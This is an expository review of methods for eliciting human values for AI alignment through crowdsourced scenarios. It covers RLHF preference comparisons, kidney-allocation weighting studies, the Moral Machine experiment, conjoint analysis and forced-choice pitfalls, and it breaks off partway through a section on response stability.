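# Eliciting human values for AI alignment with crowdsourced scenarios: methods, pitfalls and what qualitative studies can show

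## What value elicitation is, and how workers' answers reach an AI system

Value elicitation is any procedure for getting people to express their values so that someone else can record and use them. In artificial intelligence, its usual purpose is alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Developers cannot interview everyone, so they often pay people online to judge short invented situations, which are called scenarios or, by social scientists, vignettes. A scenario might describe two patients who need a kidney and ask which should get it, or show a question put to a chatbot with two possible replies and ask which is better. The answers then help determine how a system behaves, sometimes through many statistical steps and sometimes through a meeting where staff rewrite a sentence.

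### Values, value judgements and preferences

A value is something, such as fairness or honesty, that a person considers important and uses to judge actions across many situations. A value judgement is a person's verdict on one case, for instance that patient A should get the kidney. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, with no reason attached.

People can express the same preference while making different value judgements and holding different values. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, imagine a language model that receives a request for advice about stress and produces two replies, one full of practical coping strategies and one offering sympathy and encouragement. In their example, a worker under acute stress picks the sympathetic reply because she needs sympathy that week, and the training process treats her choice as a general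 preference for sympathy. Suppose instead that two workers both choose the sympathetic reply. The first thinks a chatbot should be a warm presence in people's lives, while the second thinks it should have no place in them and picked that reply because it contained the least advice. Their preferences are identical, but their value judgements differ (roughly, "this person needs comfort" and "this person should work it out alone"), and the values behind them conflict. If the same user came back every evening for a month to talk, the first worker would presumably want the chatbot to keep the user company, and the second would want it to send the user to friends. A developer could not have predicted this disagreement from the recorded choices alone.

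Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define value more narrowly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they treat values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants a place that is open and allows some intimacy. Only intimacy is a value here, since being open matters only as a means. On this definition, many of the reasons behind a worker's choice don't count as values. For example, a worker who picks the shorter of two replies because it is shorter has usually not expressed a value.

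Two people who name the same value may still disagree about a case. Arzberger and colleagues call values situated, meaning that a value's content depends on the person, the AI system and the circumstances around both. People interpret the same value differently. Fairness, for example, can mean doing as much as possible for the worst-off or treating like cases alike. How to act on a value also depends on the setting. A lender who wants to protect the worst-off should worry most about approving loans that people cannot repay, whereas a hospital with the same aim should worry most about missed diagnoses. People also rank values differently, so two opponents of hate speech may disagree about how much free speech to give up in fighting it. If this is right, researchers learn little more from a record that a worker "values fairness" than from a bare preference. Arzberger and colleagues want researchers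 to collect each judgement with the reasons and situation behind it, from workers before a system's release and from real users afterwards. A situation contains, by their account, a nearly infinite number of factors, so any real study will have to settle for a few. But they argue that people who share a culture or location often share values too, so researchers need not treat every situation as unique.

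### What an online worker does

An online worker takes paid tasks, one at a time, through a platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. A researcher posts a study with its fee and expected length, and sets who may take part. The worker accepts, reads a consent page, the instructions and the scenario, then picks an answer from a list or a scale. Some studies follow this with a justification prompt, an instruction to explain the answer in writing. Studies usually also include an attention check, a question with a known right answer that researchers use to catch people who click without reading. The researcher then approves the work and the platform pays the worker.

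A study of kidney exchanges illustrates the scale of such work. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm decides who swaps with whom. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) first asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to name four facts about patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. The task took nine minutes on average and paid $0.85, or about $5.70 an hour. Workers named age as relevant 80 times, behaviour affecting health (such as drinking) 53 times, general health 44 times and having dependents 18 times. The researchers kept the top three. They had mentioned age as an example in the instructions, which they concede probably raised its count.

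They then paid 289 new workers $1.00 each to imagine allocating a single kidney. Each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had either one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. These traits make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. Each worker saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each should get the kidney. Half the workers saw every pair with the two patients' positions on the screen reversed, in case people favour whoever comes first.

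### Four routes from an answer to a system

Klingefjord and colleagues split the problem of aligning AI with human values into three stages: eliciting values from people, reconciling them into an alignment target, and training a model on the target. Their own procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, covers the first two. An alignment target is what developers train or test a system against, though Klingefjord and colleagues define it more strictly as a data structure that can be turned into an objective function, the quantity that training tries to maximise. Crowdsourced scenarios belong to the first stage, and the focus here is on that stage and how it affects the second. If people aren't asked for their reasons during elicitation, those reasons won't be available when somebody has to reconcile conflicting answers.

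The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model produces two or more replies to the same prompt, and workers say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that it tends to produce high-scoring replies. A variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

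The step from choices to scores needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value to the chooser. For two replies A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), it comes to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training works in reverse, finding the scores that best fit the recorded choices. If three quarters of the workers pick A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1, whether a quarter of the workers hold a different value or all of them share one value but choose inconsistently. This ambiguity is not rare, since Arzberger and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 63% to 77% among RLHF annotators.

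Companies still use comparisons for their strongest models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says that post-training aimed at the values written in Claude's constitution, so it evidently uses both comparisons and written values as training targets.

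Answers can also become weights in an allocation algorithm, as the kidney choices did. Workers chose the patient who was young, rarely drank and was otherwise healthy in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, against 56.1% for a 70-year-old with the same habits and health. Freedman and colleagues estimated a weight for each of the eight profiles and added the weights to the matching algorithm, which uses them only to choose among solutions that achieve the largest possible number of transplants. In simulations, the exact size of the weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked the patients. But using weights at all markedly raised or lowered the chances of pairs with hard-to-match blood types, depending on their profile. The researchers offered this as a proof of concept and said that real use would require doctors, policy-makers and participants in the exchange to help set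 the weights.

A third possibility is a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a response. Workers may rate criteria that someone else wrote or write their own, or researchers may draw them from the reasons workers give in writing, as in OpenAI's CoVal project. A grader, often another language model, checks each response against the list and adds up the points. Rubrics are attractive because anyone can read them and object to a particular criterion, which nobody can do with the inside of a reward model.

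Finally, answers can lead a company to revise its written principles. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their choices, scored ready-made rubric items and wrote their own. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because the model was itself trained on human preference data and its rankings may reflect that training as well as the text. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

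OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into amendments. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that raised agreement with the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. Internal reviewers weighed the proposals against safety policy and products already under way, then adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document and collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. In this process, the workers' answers are advice, and OpenAI decides how to use them.

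### The argument against preferences

Reward models and kidney weights both rest on preferences alone. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is a poor foundation. They criticise four theses, which they together call preferentism: that human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

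1. A preference is thin. It puts one option above another and carries no information beyond "better", whether one takes it as a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement.
2. People construct their preferences out of reasons and values. These involve thick concepts such as honesty or helpfulness, which describe and evaluate at the same time.
3. To work out what someone would endorse in a new situation, one has to know the reasons behind the old choices.
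4. Some values are incommensurable. A person may neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good.
5. Preferences change over time, and they depend on context and on other people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences cannot be the basic representation of what people value or the target of alignment. They would align each system with normative standards suited to its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards.

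The first premise is close to a definition. An example for the fourth is someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Giving each option a single score can only show that one is better or that they are exactly equal, and neither may be true for this person. Forced choices hide such cases because a worker shown two patients must pick one, even if the worker finds neither choice better and doesn't consider them equal.

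The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which a defender of preferences should contest. Given enough comparisons, choices alone would distinguish the two workers who liked the sympathetic reply; the case of the man who returns every evening would be enough. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) answers this objection by arguing that the number of possible comparisons is infinite. Somebody has to select a few, and cannot select well without some idea of which values might be at stake. To find out whether a person values integrity, one might set truth-telling against kindness, or promise-keeping against pressure, but only someone who already understands integrity would know to ask about these cases. This seems right, but it shows that preference methods need help from a theory of values without showing that they fail.

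Edelman and colleagues add that a choice mixes values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships out of ambition produces the same data as someone who does so for fear of what their family will say. Edelman and colleagues argue that free-text principles, too, lack the structure needed to tell a value from a slogan or to apply it reliably in a new case. Their alternative, called thick models of value, is, they say, still mostly theoretical.

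Preference data is cheap to collect. The second kidney survey yielded 8,092 comparisons for $289 in fees, or under four cents each, which is far less than interviews would cost. The answers are also comparable, since everyone faced the same 28 pairs, and they can be used for prediction. A reward model can score replies that no worker has seen, and Klingefjord and colleagues, who criticise the approach, acknowledge that it has scaled to very large models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people trade one consideration against another without much distress. Some decisions also require a ranking. When only one kidney is available, someone has to choose who gets it, even with a full account of everyone's reasons.

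Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are among the critics, offer a further defence: workers in RLHF mostly do not report what they personally want. They judge how good a reply is of its kind, for example by how well it follows the instructions. On this view, their comparisons may be perfectly good evidence about how to apply a standard that the company has chosen, but it would be a mistake to describe the result as the workers' values.

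### How far the field relies on preferences

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked how common that mistake is in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four highly cited papers, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two of the researchers then answered a list of questions about each paper. They found no definition or description of "values" in 79% of the papers, and no mention of whose values were meant in 91%. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% used principles, and that 90% treated values as measurable. Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of human raters.

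The sample behind these percentages leans towards preferences, because all four starting papers concern preference learning or assistants of the kind that companies train with it. It also stops in 2024. The readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 53% of the time on whether its conception of value was thin or thick, so their finding that 66% were thin is shaky. There is some independent support for the findings on definitions. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers, found mainly through a database search, and reported that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes absent.

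A few researchers have carefully distinguished the preferences of a particular group from human values more broadly. Smart and colleagues quote the OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 on human feedback in 2022 as saying it had aligned the model with the stated preferences of one group, mostly its own labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

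## The scenario: what it varies, what it holds fixed and which answers it allows

A scenario has four parts: a situation that respondents must take as given, features that the researcher can vary, a question, and a list of permitted answers. In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, the situation was one kidney and two patients who needed it. The features were age, drinking and general health, and the only permitted answers were the two patients. A worker read, for example, that patient W.A. was 30, had one drink per month before diagnosis and had no other major health problems. The text didn't mention the patients' sex, family or time on the waiting list, so workers had to ignore or imagine these details.

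Researchers use three kinds of scenario. A bare dilemma is a single situation with a single question. The best known is the trolley problem, in which respondents decide whether someone may divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill several people onto one where it will kill fewer. A factorial set contains many versions of one situation, with chosen features varied independently. A narrative gives the reader a role in a story. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one in which the reader is an explosives expert preparing to demolish a skyscraper. A teenager several floors below is about to set off a charge by accident, which would bring the building down on him, the expert and a crowd of spectators. The teenager is too far away to hear a warning, so the expert kills him by dropping a cinderblock on his head. In the paper's survey, 72% of respondents judged this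 permissible.

### Why two stories cannot isolate a feature

If more people approve of diverting the trolley than of dropping the cinderblock, any of several differences between the scenarios could explain the gap, as could the wording. The expert uses personal force, saves his own life as well as the crowd's, and needs the teenager's death as a means, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. The teenager would also have died anyway. Nie and colleagues list all of these among the factors that psychologists have found to affect moral judgements.

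Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, describe the same problem in an experiment on attitudes to immigration. Participants read a news article about either a Russian or a Mexican immigrant, and only his face, name and country of origin differed between versions. Readers presumably associate those details with education, language and religion, so nobody can say which of them produced the difference in attitudes. Hainmueller and colleagues call such features "aliased". A researcher can avoid this by changing a single word, for example by asking whether the country should admit more "low-skilled" or "high-skilled" immigrants. But then each study tests only one feature, and people made to concentrate on it may answer differently than they would if they were considering several.

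A factorial design varies several features at once, independently of each other. If separate random draws set a patient's age and drinking, young and old patients will, on average, include the same proportion of heavy drinkers. When workers then choose the young patients more often, drinking cannot be the reason. Freedman and colleagues achieved this balance by using every combination of their three features. Their published results imply that 30-year-olds won 69% of their comparisons and 70-year-olds 31%. Light drinkers won 66% and heavy drinkers 34%, while patients with no other illness won 59% and those with skin cancer in remission 41%. If the survey had compared only a healthy young light drinker with an old heavy drinker who had a history of cancer, nearly everyone would have picked the former, and the researchers would not have learned which difference mattered.

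Sociologists and market researchers developed this method separately in the 1970s. Sociologists call it the factorial survey and market researchers call it conjoint analysis. The researcher must control which features appear together, so stories written by crowd workers or copied from internet forums are a poor substitute, however realistic they are. For *MoCa*, Nie and colleagues preferred stories that psychologists had written to test particular factors, and gathered 206 of them from 24 papers. *MoCa* concedes in its appendix that its estimated effects may still be biased, because the stories were selected from existing experiments rather than randomly generated.

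### The Moral Machine

The largest factorial study of this kind, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), concerned self-driving cars. On a website opened in June 2016, anyone could judge accidents in which a car's brakes have failed and somebody must die. Users saw drawings of two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved, and clicked the one they preferred. They could also click a button to read a written description. The study collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

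"The Moral Machine experiment" studied nine factors: whether the car spares humans or pets, more lives or fewer, the young or the elderly, women or men, the fit or the less fit, people of higher or lower social status, pedestrians crossing legally or jaywalkers, and pedestrians or passengers, and whether it stays on course or swerves. Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 came from about 26 million possibilities, two each on species, number, age, gender, fitness and status. In all 12, the software also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

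The researchers summarised each factor by its average marginal component effect, a measure that Hainmueller and colleagues had introduced. To define it for age, take one version of a dilemma and find the probability that people spare a group when it is young. Subtract the probability that they spare it when it is old and everything else is the same, then average this difference over all the versions of everything else. In symbols, if Y(a, z) is the probability of sparing a group of age a when the other features are z,

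effect of age = average over z of [ Y(young, z) − Y(old, z) ]

No respondent has to see every version, and none does. When features are randomised, a feature's effect equals the difference between two observed averages, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains. For age, the share of young groups spared was 0.49 higher than the share of old groups spared. Sparing one group in these dilemmas means killing the other, so users choosing between young and old spared the young about three times in four.

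Species, number of lives and age had the strongest effects, and the characters users spared most were the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman. Users also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Awad and colleagues pointed out that the preference for sparing the young clashes with a German government ethics commission's 2017 proposal to prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. They argued that policymakers who depart from the public's preference on this point should expect to have to explain why, but did not argue that policymakers should follow it.

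The researchers also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. These comparisons rest on a self-selected sample of website visitors, which Awad and colleagues describe as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public interested in driverless cars. The scenarios were also unrealistically certain, because the car always identified children correctly and everyone in its path always died.

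### What an average effect leaves out

An average effect combines the direction of each person's preference with how often that preference decides their choices. Suppose patients differ only in age and drinking, both of which vary at random. Among the respondents, 60% care most about drinking but favour the older patient when two patients drink equally. The other 40% always favour the younger patient and consider drinking only when the patients are the same age. Being young lowers a patient's chance of selection from 62.5% to 37.5% among the majority and raises it from 25% to 75% among the minority. The average effect of youth is therefore 0.6 × (−25) + 0.4 × 50 = +5 percentage points, even though most respondents would favour the older patient when all else is equal.

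*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that this reversal can occur even when every respondent is rational. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2022) defends the measure as a meaningful way to aggregate individual preferences. Both papers can be right. The average measures how much a feature changes an option's chances when options differ in many ways at once, which may be what a designer needs to know, but it does not measure how many people prefer that feature. This distinction matters less for the Moral Machine's strongest results. No individual's effect can exceed 1, so an average of 0.49 means that people making at least about half of the decisions lean towards the young. The averages for weaker findings, such as those on fitness and status, are too small to support a similar conclusion.

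Opposite views can also cancel out entirely in an average. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes an immigration experiment in which the average effects suggested that country of origin made little difference, although highly ethnocentric respondents may have favoured some countries over others. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the same kind of design to study AI regulation, with 14,239 respondents each judging nine pairs of proposals. Its main results are marginal means, which give, for each feature, the share of proposals containing it that respondents chose. Marginal means need no reference level but have the same limitation as average effects. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports both measures and warns that neither is a majority preference.

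### The missing option of equal treatment

Users of the Moral Machine could choose whom a car should kill, but could not answer that it should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this omission produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a simpler survey, which asked one general question per feature. In one version, the gender question offered two answers, to program cars to kill men and save women or to kill women and save men. The other version added a third answer, to treat the lives of men and women equally.

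When forced to choose, 87.7% of participants saved women, but when equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. The forced version otherwise reproduced the Moral Machine's global pattern, so differences in the sample or method are unlikely to explain the result. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues accepted that their users had no way to state a preference for equality, but argued that they could still have shown one through their choices. Every dilemma involved at least two factors, so someone who thought age irrelevant could have decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. They also objected that the word "kill" appeared in the two unequal answers but not in the third, equal one, which could just as truthfully have been worded to say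 that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study with 843 Americans, they reworded the third option so that cars would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues noted that on half of the questions, support for the equal answer was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the first wording. On jaywalking the result reversed, with 53.1% now preferring to spare people who obey the law.

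The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, users who agreed to help further could set a slider for each factor, for instance between a baby and an elderly person, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The 585,531 people who used the sliders still favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and the law-abiding. For gender, fitness, swerving and pedestrians against passengers, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences, the most common position was equal treatment. The two sets of answers clearly conflicted only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

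The two sides therefore agree about gender, fitness and status: most people do not want cars programmed to consider these, whatever they choose when forced to. They still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider users leaned towards children. The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear, because each slider started at the software's estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices just made, rather than at the midpoint. This probably pulled answers towards those choices. Awad and colleagues also did a count of only the people who moved a given slider, but that does not remove the pull.

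People may also be consistent when they say that cars should ignore age but that, if one must choose between a child and a pensioner, one should save the child. A forced choice records only the second opinion, but a company deciding whether its cars should detect age at all needs to know the first.

### From kidney choices to weights

Unlike the designers of the Moral Machine, Freedman and colleagues let workers propose the features. Two researchers independently sorted the first 100 workers' suggestions into categories, and the team then discarded any feature the existing allocation system already used, such as medical compatibility. For each remaining feature, they compared how many workers thought it should count with how many thought it should not. For example, 80 workers thought age should count and 10 thought it should not, while for dependents the numbers were 18 and 5. The team kept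 only the top three features because mentions dropped sharply after the third.

This procedure measures what comes to people's minds as well as what they approve of. Of the workers' mentions of dependents, 78% favoured counting them, close to the 83% for general health. Dependents were excluded mainly because few people thought of them, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that workers might have endorsed other features if asked directly. Later evidence suggests that the omission mattered. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) included dependents in its kidney scenarios, and respondents generally favoured patients who had more of them.

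The researchers also had to choose levels for each feature, and the results apply only to those levels. Patients were either 30 or 70 years old, so the survey doesn't show how people would choose between a 45-year-old and a 55-year-old. The researchers specified that the drinking took place before diagnosis, since patients who drink afterwards are taken off the waiting list. If they had chosen a different illness, the weight for health would presumably have been different.

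To turn the choices of the 289 workers in the main survey into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. Each patient profile i has a positive weight w_i, and

P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Developers use this formula to train reward models, with w equal to the exponential of the score r. Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can be fixed at 1. In the paper's example, 100 people judge each pair of three patients. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting weights are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The fit is not exact because two free weights must fit three results. Multiplying the odds of a over b (63 to 37) by those of b over c (58 to 42) gives about 2.35 to 1, or 70 choices of a over c instead of the observed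 72. If a group preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of weights could reproduce its choices.

The eight kidney patients received the following weights.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
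| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The weights predict that the first patient beats the second 81% of the time, since 1 / 1.236 is 0.81. Averaged over all seven opponents, the prediction for the first patient is 94%, exactly what the workers did. That agreement is no evidence for the model, because the standard fitting method forces it whenever every pair appears equally often. A more informative check is to replace the seven free weights with one number per feature, as Freedman and colleagues also did. Being 70 multiplies a patient's weight by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and a history of skin cancer by 0.291. All three together give 0.0034, against 0.0028 when each patient has a separate weight, and the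 ranking of the eight patients is identical. So the features combined in a simple way, with no sign that, say, drinking counted very differently against the old than against the young. (The published table appears to list this second set of weights against the wrong patients. The numbers multiply correctly only if one reads them in order of the patients' identification numbers.)

Weights of 1 and 0.236 mean that workers chose to save the first patient about four times as often as the second. As Freedman and colleagues point out, this does not mean that saving the first is four times as important. If everyone chose the same patient because of a trivial difference, the ratio would grow without limit.

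They used the weights only to break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants, because nobody had asked workers whether two young patients should come before three older ones. In the simplest case, two patients with blood type B need the same match, and the weights determine who gets it.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the weights. A patient's profile made no difference without the weights, but with them the top-ranked patients found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked. The exact weights mattered little, since the matches hardly changed when the researchers replaced them with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 and 0.999 down to 0.993. This is probably because most ties involve swapping one patient for another, where only the order counts. The order did matter, and it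 depended on which three features the researchers had kept.

### Letting people decline to choose

The kidney workers had to pick one of the two patients every time. McElfresh and colleagues tested the effect of also letting respondents leave the decision to a coin flip. They gave 15 kidney questions to 60 people who had to pick a patient and to 62 who could also choose the coin flip. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

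Many people who would rather not choose between two patients evidently still lean toward one, and their leaning counts as a vote when the question forces a choice. The forced group chose the more popular patient in 83% of answers. In the group allowed to flip a coin, that patient's share was 89% after dropping the coin flips and 77% after counting each as half a vote for each patient. Both adjustments would have recovered the forced result if people who declined to choose considered the options equal, as analysts often assume. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the forced result implies that about 70% of the would-be coin flips went to the more popular patient.

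McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Respondents overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when that was allowed. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the forced choices would give the lighter drinker a much larger weight, and an allocation system using it would consistently penalise the other patient for a difference that most respondents thought should not decide who gets the kidney.

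People may flip a coin because the patients are too similar, because both deserve the kidney, because each has an advantage the other lacks, or because they do not want to play God. McElfresh and colleagues modeled several of these reasons mathematically. Each model assigns a score S to three responses: choosing patient i, choosing patient j and flipping a coin. The probability of a response is exp(S) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all three. In the model for patients who are too similar, u is the value that the person places on a patient, and S is u(i) − u(j) for choosing i, u(j) − u(i) for choosing j, and a constant λ for flipping. With λ = 1, a person who values both patients equally flips 58% of the time. If the two values differ by 2, the person flips 27% of the time and chooses the patient they value more 72% of the time. In another model, people flip when they value both patients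 highly, however large the difference.

To test the models, the researchers gave 40 random pairs of patients to each of 132 people, who could choose to flip a coin. Among the 106 who did so at least once, the similarity model fit best for 29 and the model in which both patients are attractive fit best for 22. A neural network, which doesn't explain anyone's choices, fit best for 30. These counts are rough because only 20 answers per person were available for fitting, but they do show that "flip a coin" can mean different things. To learn what someone meant by it, researchers would have to offer the reasons as separate options or ask for them.

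The permitted answers also affect what an AI system can learn. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, on the same kinds of kidney question. The models almost never chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers reworded the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Four small open models did begin to flip after the researchers trained them on a few thousand human answers that included coin flips. But more than 60% of their flips came where the human had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the human had flipped.

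The same study shows that results depend on which features a scenario varies. When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority. When one patient was younger and the other drank less, many models favored the lighter drinker, whereas people favored the younger patient. A test that varied only one feature at a time would have missed this disagreement.

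Some designs give respondents more freedom without adding a third option. In a study of presidential candidates, Hainmueller and colleagues had respondents choose between two candidates and then rate each from one to seven, so someone could pick one and still rate both low. They also put the candidates' features in a random order, fixed for each respondent, in case people give more weight to whatever comes first or last. In their immigration study, they ruled out implausible combinations, such as a doctor without a college education. Such restrictions keep the scenarios believable but reintroduce some correlation between features, which researchers then have to account for in the analysis.

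### Leaving the story unfinished

All these designs require the researcher to know beforehand which features and answers are worth offering. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (Liao and Muller, 2019) instead uses participatory design fictions, which are deliberately incomplete stories about a future technology. The researcher fixes the setting, the characters and a decision at which the story stops. Participants then write the rest, supplying the features that matter and the possible answers.

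In one of Liao and Muller's stories, two parents returning to work visit an online shop to order a robot nanny for their baby, Ariel. They copy their friends' settings and begin to adjust the robot's personality, skin colour and gender. The story then stops, and participants say what the parents choose. Liao and Muller included a final paragraph, in which the parents accept their friends' settings for everything else, to make participants think about their own values in relation to other people's.

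Six volunteers responded to the stories in interviews, writing tasks and a short workshop. Interviews were better at bringing out the reasons for a choice, while people who wrote alone were more willing to describe its consequences. The workshop group drew up the list of settings that the shop should offer, rather than having to agree on one robot nanny. Some of the values participants raised, such as accountability and trust, were already on standard lists. Others were specific to childcare, including family traditions of language and habit, and the child's social development. Participants differed widely on how much autonomy and privacy the robot should have.

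In another story, an orchard owner was deciding between robot apple pickers and migrant workers. Participants rejected the choice and proposed alternatives, such as hiring people to pick the most expensive varieties and using robots for the rest. A forced-choice survey would have made them choose one, and the researchers would not have learned that participants thought the question was badly posed.

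This freedom makes the answers hard to compare. No two participants answer the same question, so researchers cannot estimate how much a feature matters or how many people hold a view. Liao and Muller also found the responses so individual that they saw difficulties in standardizing how the stories are written or how values are extracted from them by computer. Their evidence is preliminary, since it comes from a handful of people, some of whom were attending a conference on human-computer interaction. They suggest using unfinished stories first, to discover which considerations and answers people would raise, and then writing closed scenarios around those. Freedman and colleagues did a brief version of this when they asked their first 100 workers an open question, although the workers could propose only features, not answers.

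## Whether an answer to a scenario expresses a settled value

Suppose a worker gives the kidney to a 30-year-old rather than a 70-year-old, and a researcher concludes that she values giving everyone a chance at a full life. That inference needs four premises:

1. She would give the same answer if the researcher asked again.
2. She would give it if the researcher described the case in other words or another order.
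3. She would do the same if the kidney were real.
4. She chose as she did because of that value.

A value is settled if it guides a person's judgments consistently across occasions, wordings and circumstances. Most surveys cannot show this, because respondents answer each question only once, in one wording, about hypothetical people.

### Asking the same question again

Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when a scenario is repeated. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the percentage of times a participant, shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, chose the one they picked most often. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin twenty times would score about 59% on average, because chance alone usually puts one patient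 ahead.

The researchers recruited 30 people on Prolific for a first study and 82 for a second, and asked each to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six pairs appeared in every session (twice per session in the second study), with the patients switching sides and their features reordered so that participants would not recognise the pairs. The researchers meant three of these pairs to be easy and three to be hard. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and supported two elderly dependents. The second would gain 20 years and supported one, but had waited longer and could work more hours. After excluding people who gave fewer than half of the 600 answers, and every session with a failed attention check, the researchers had 19 participants left in the first study and 52 in the second.

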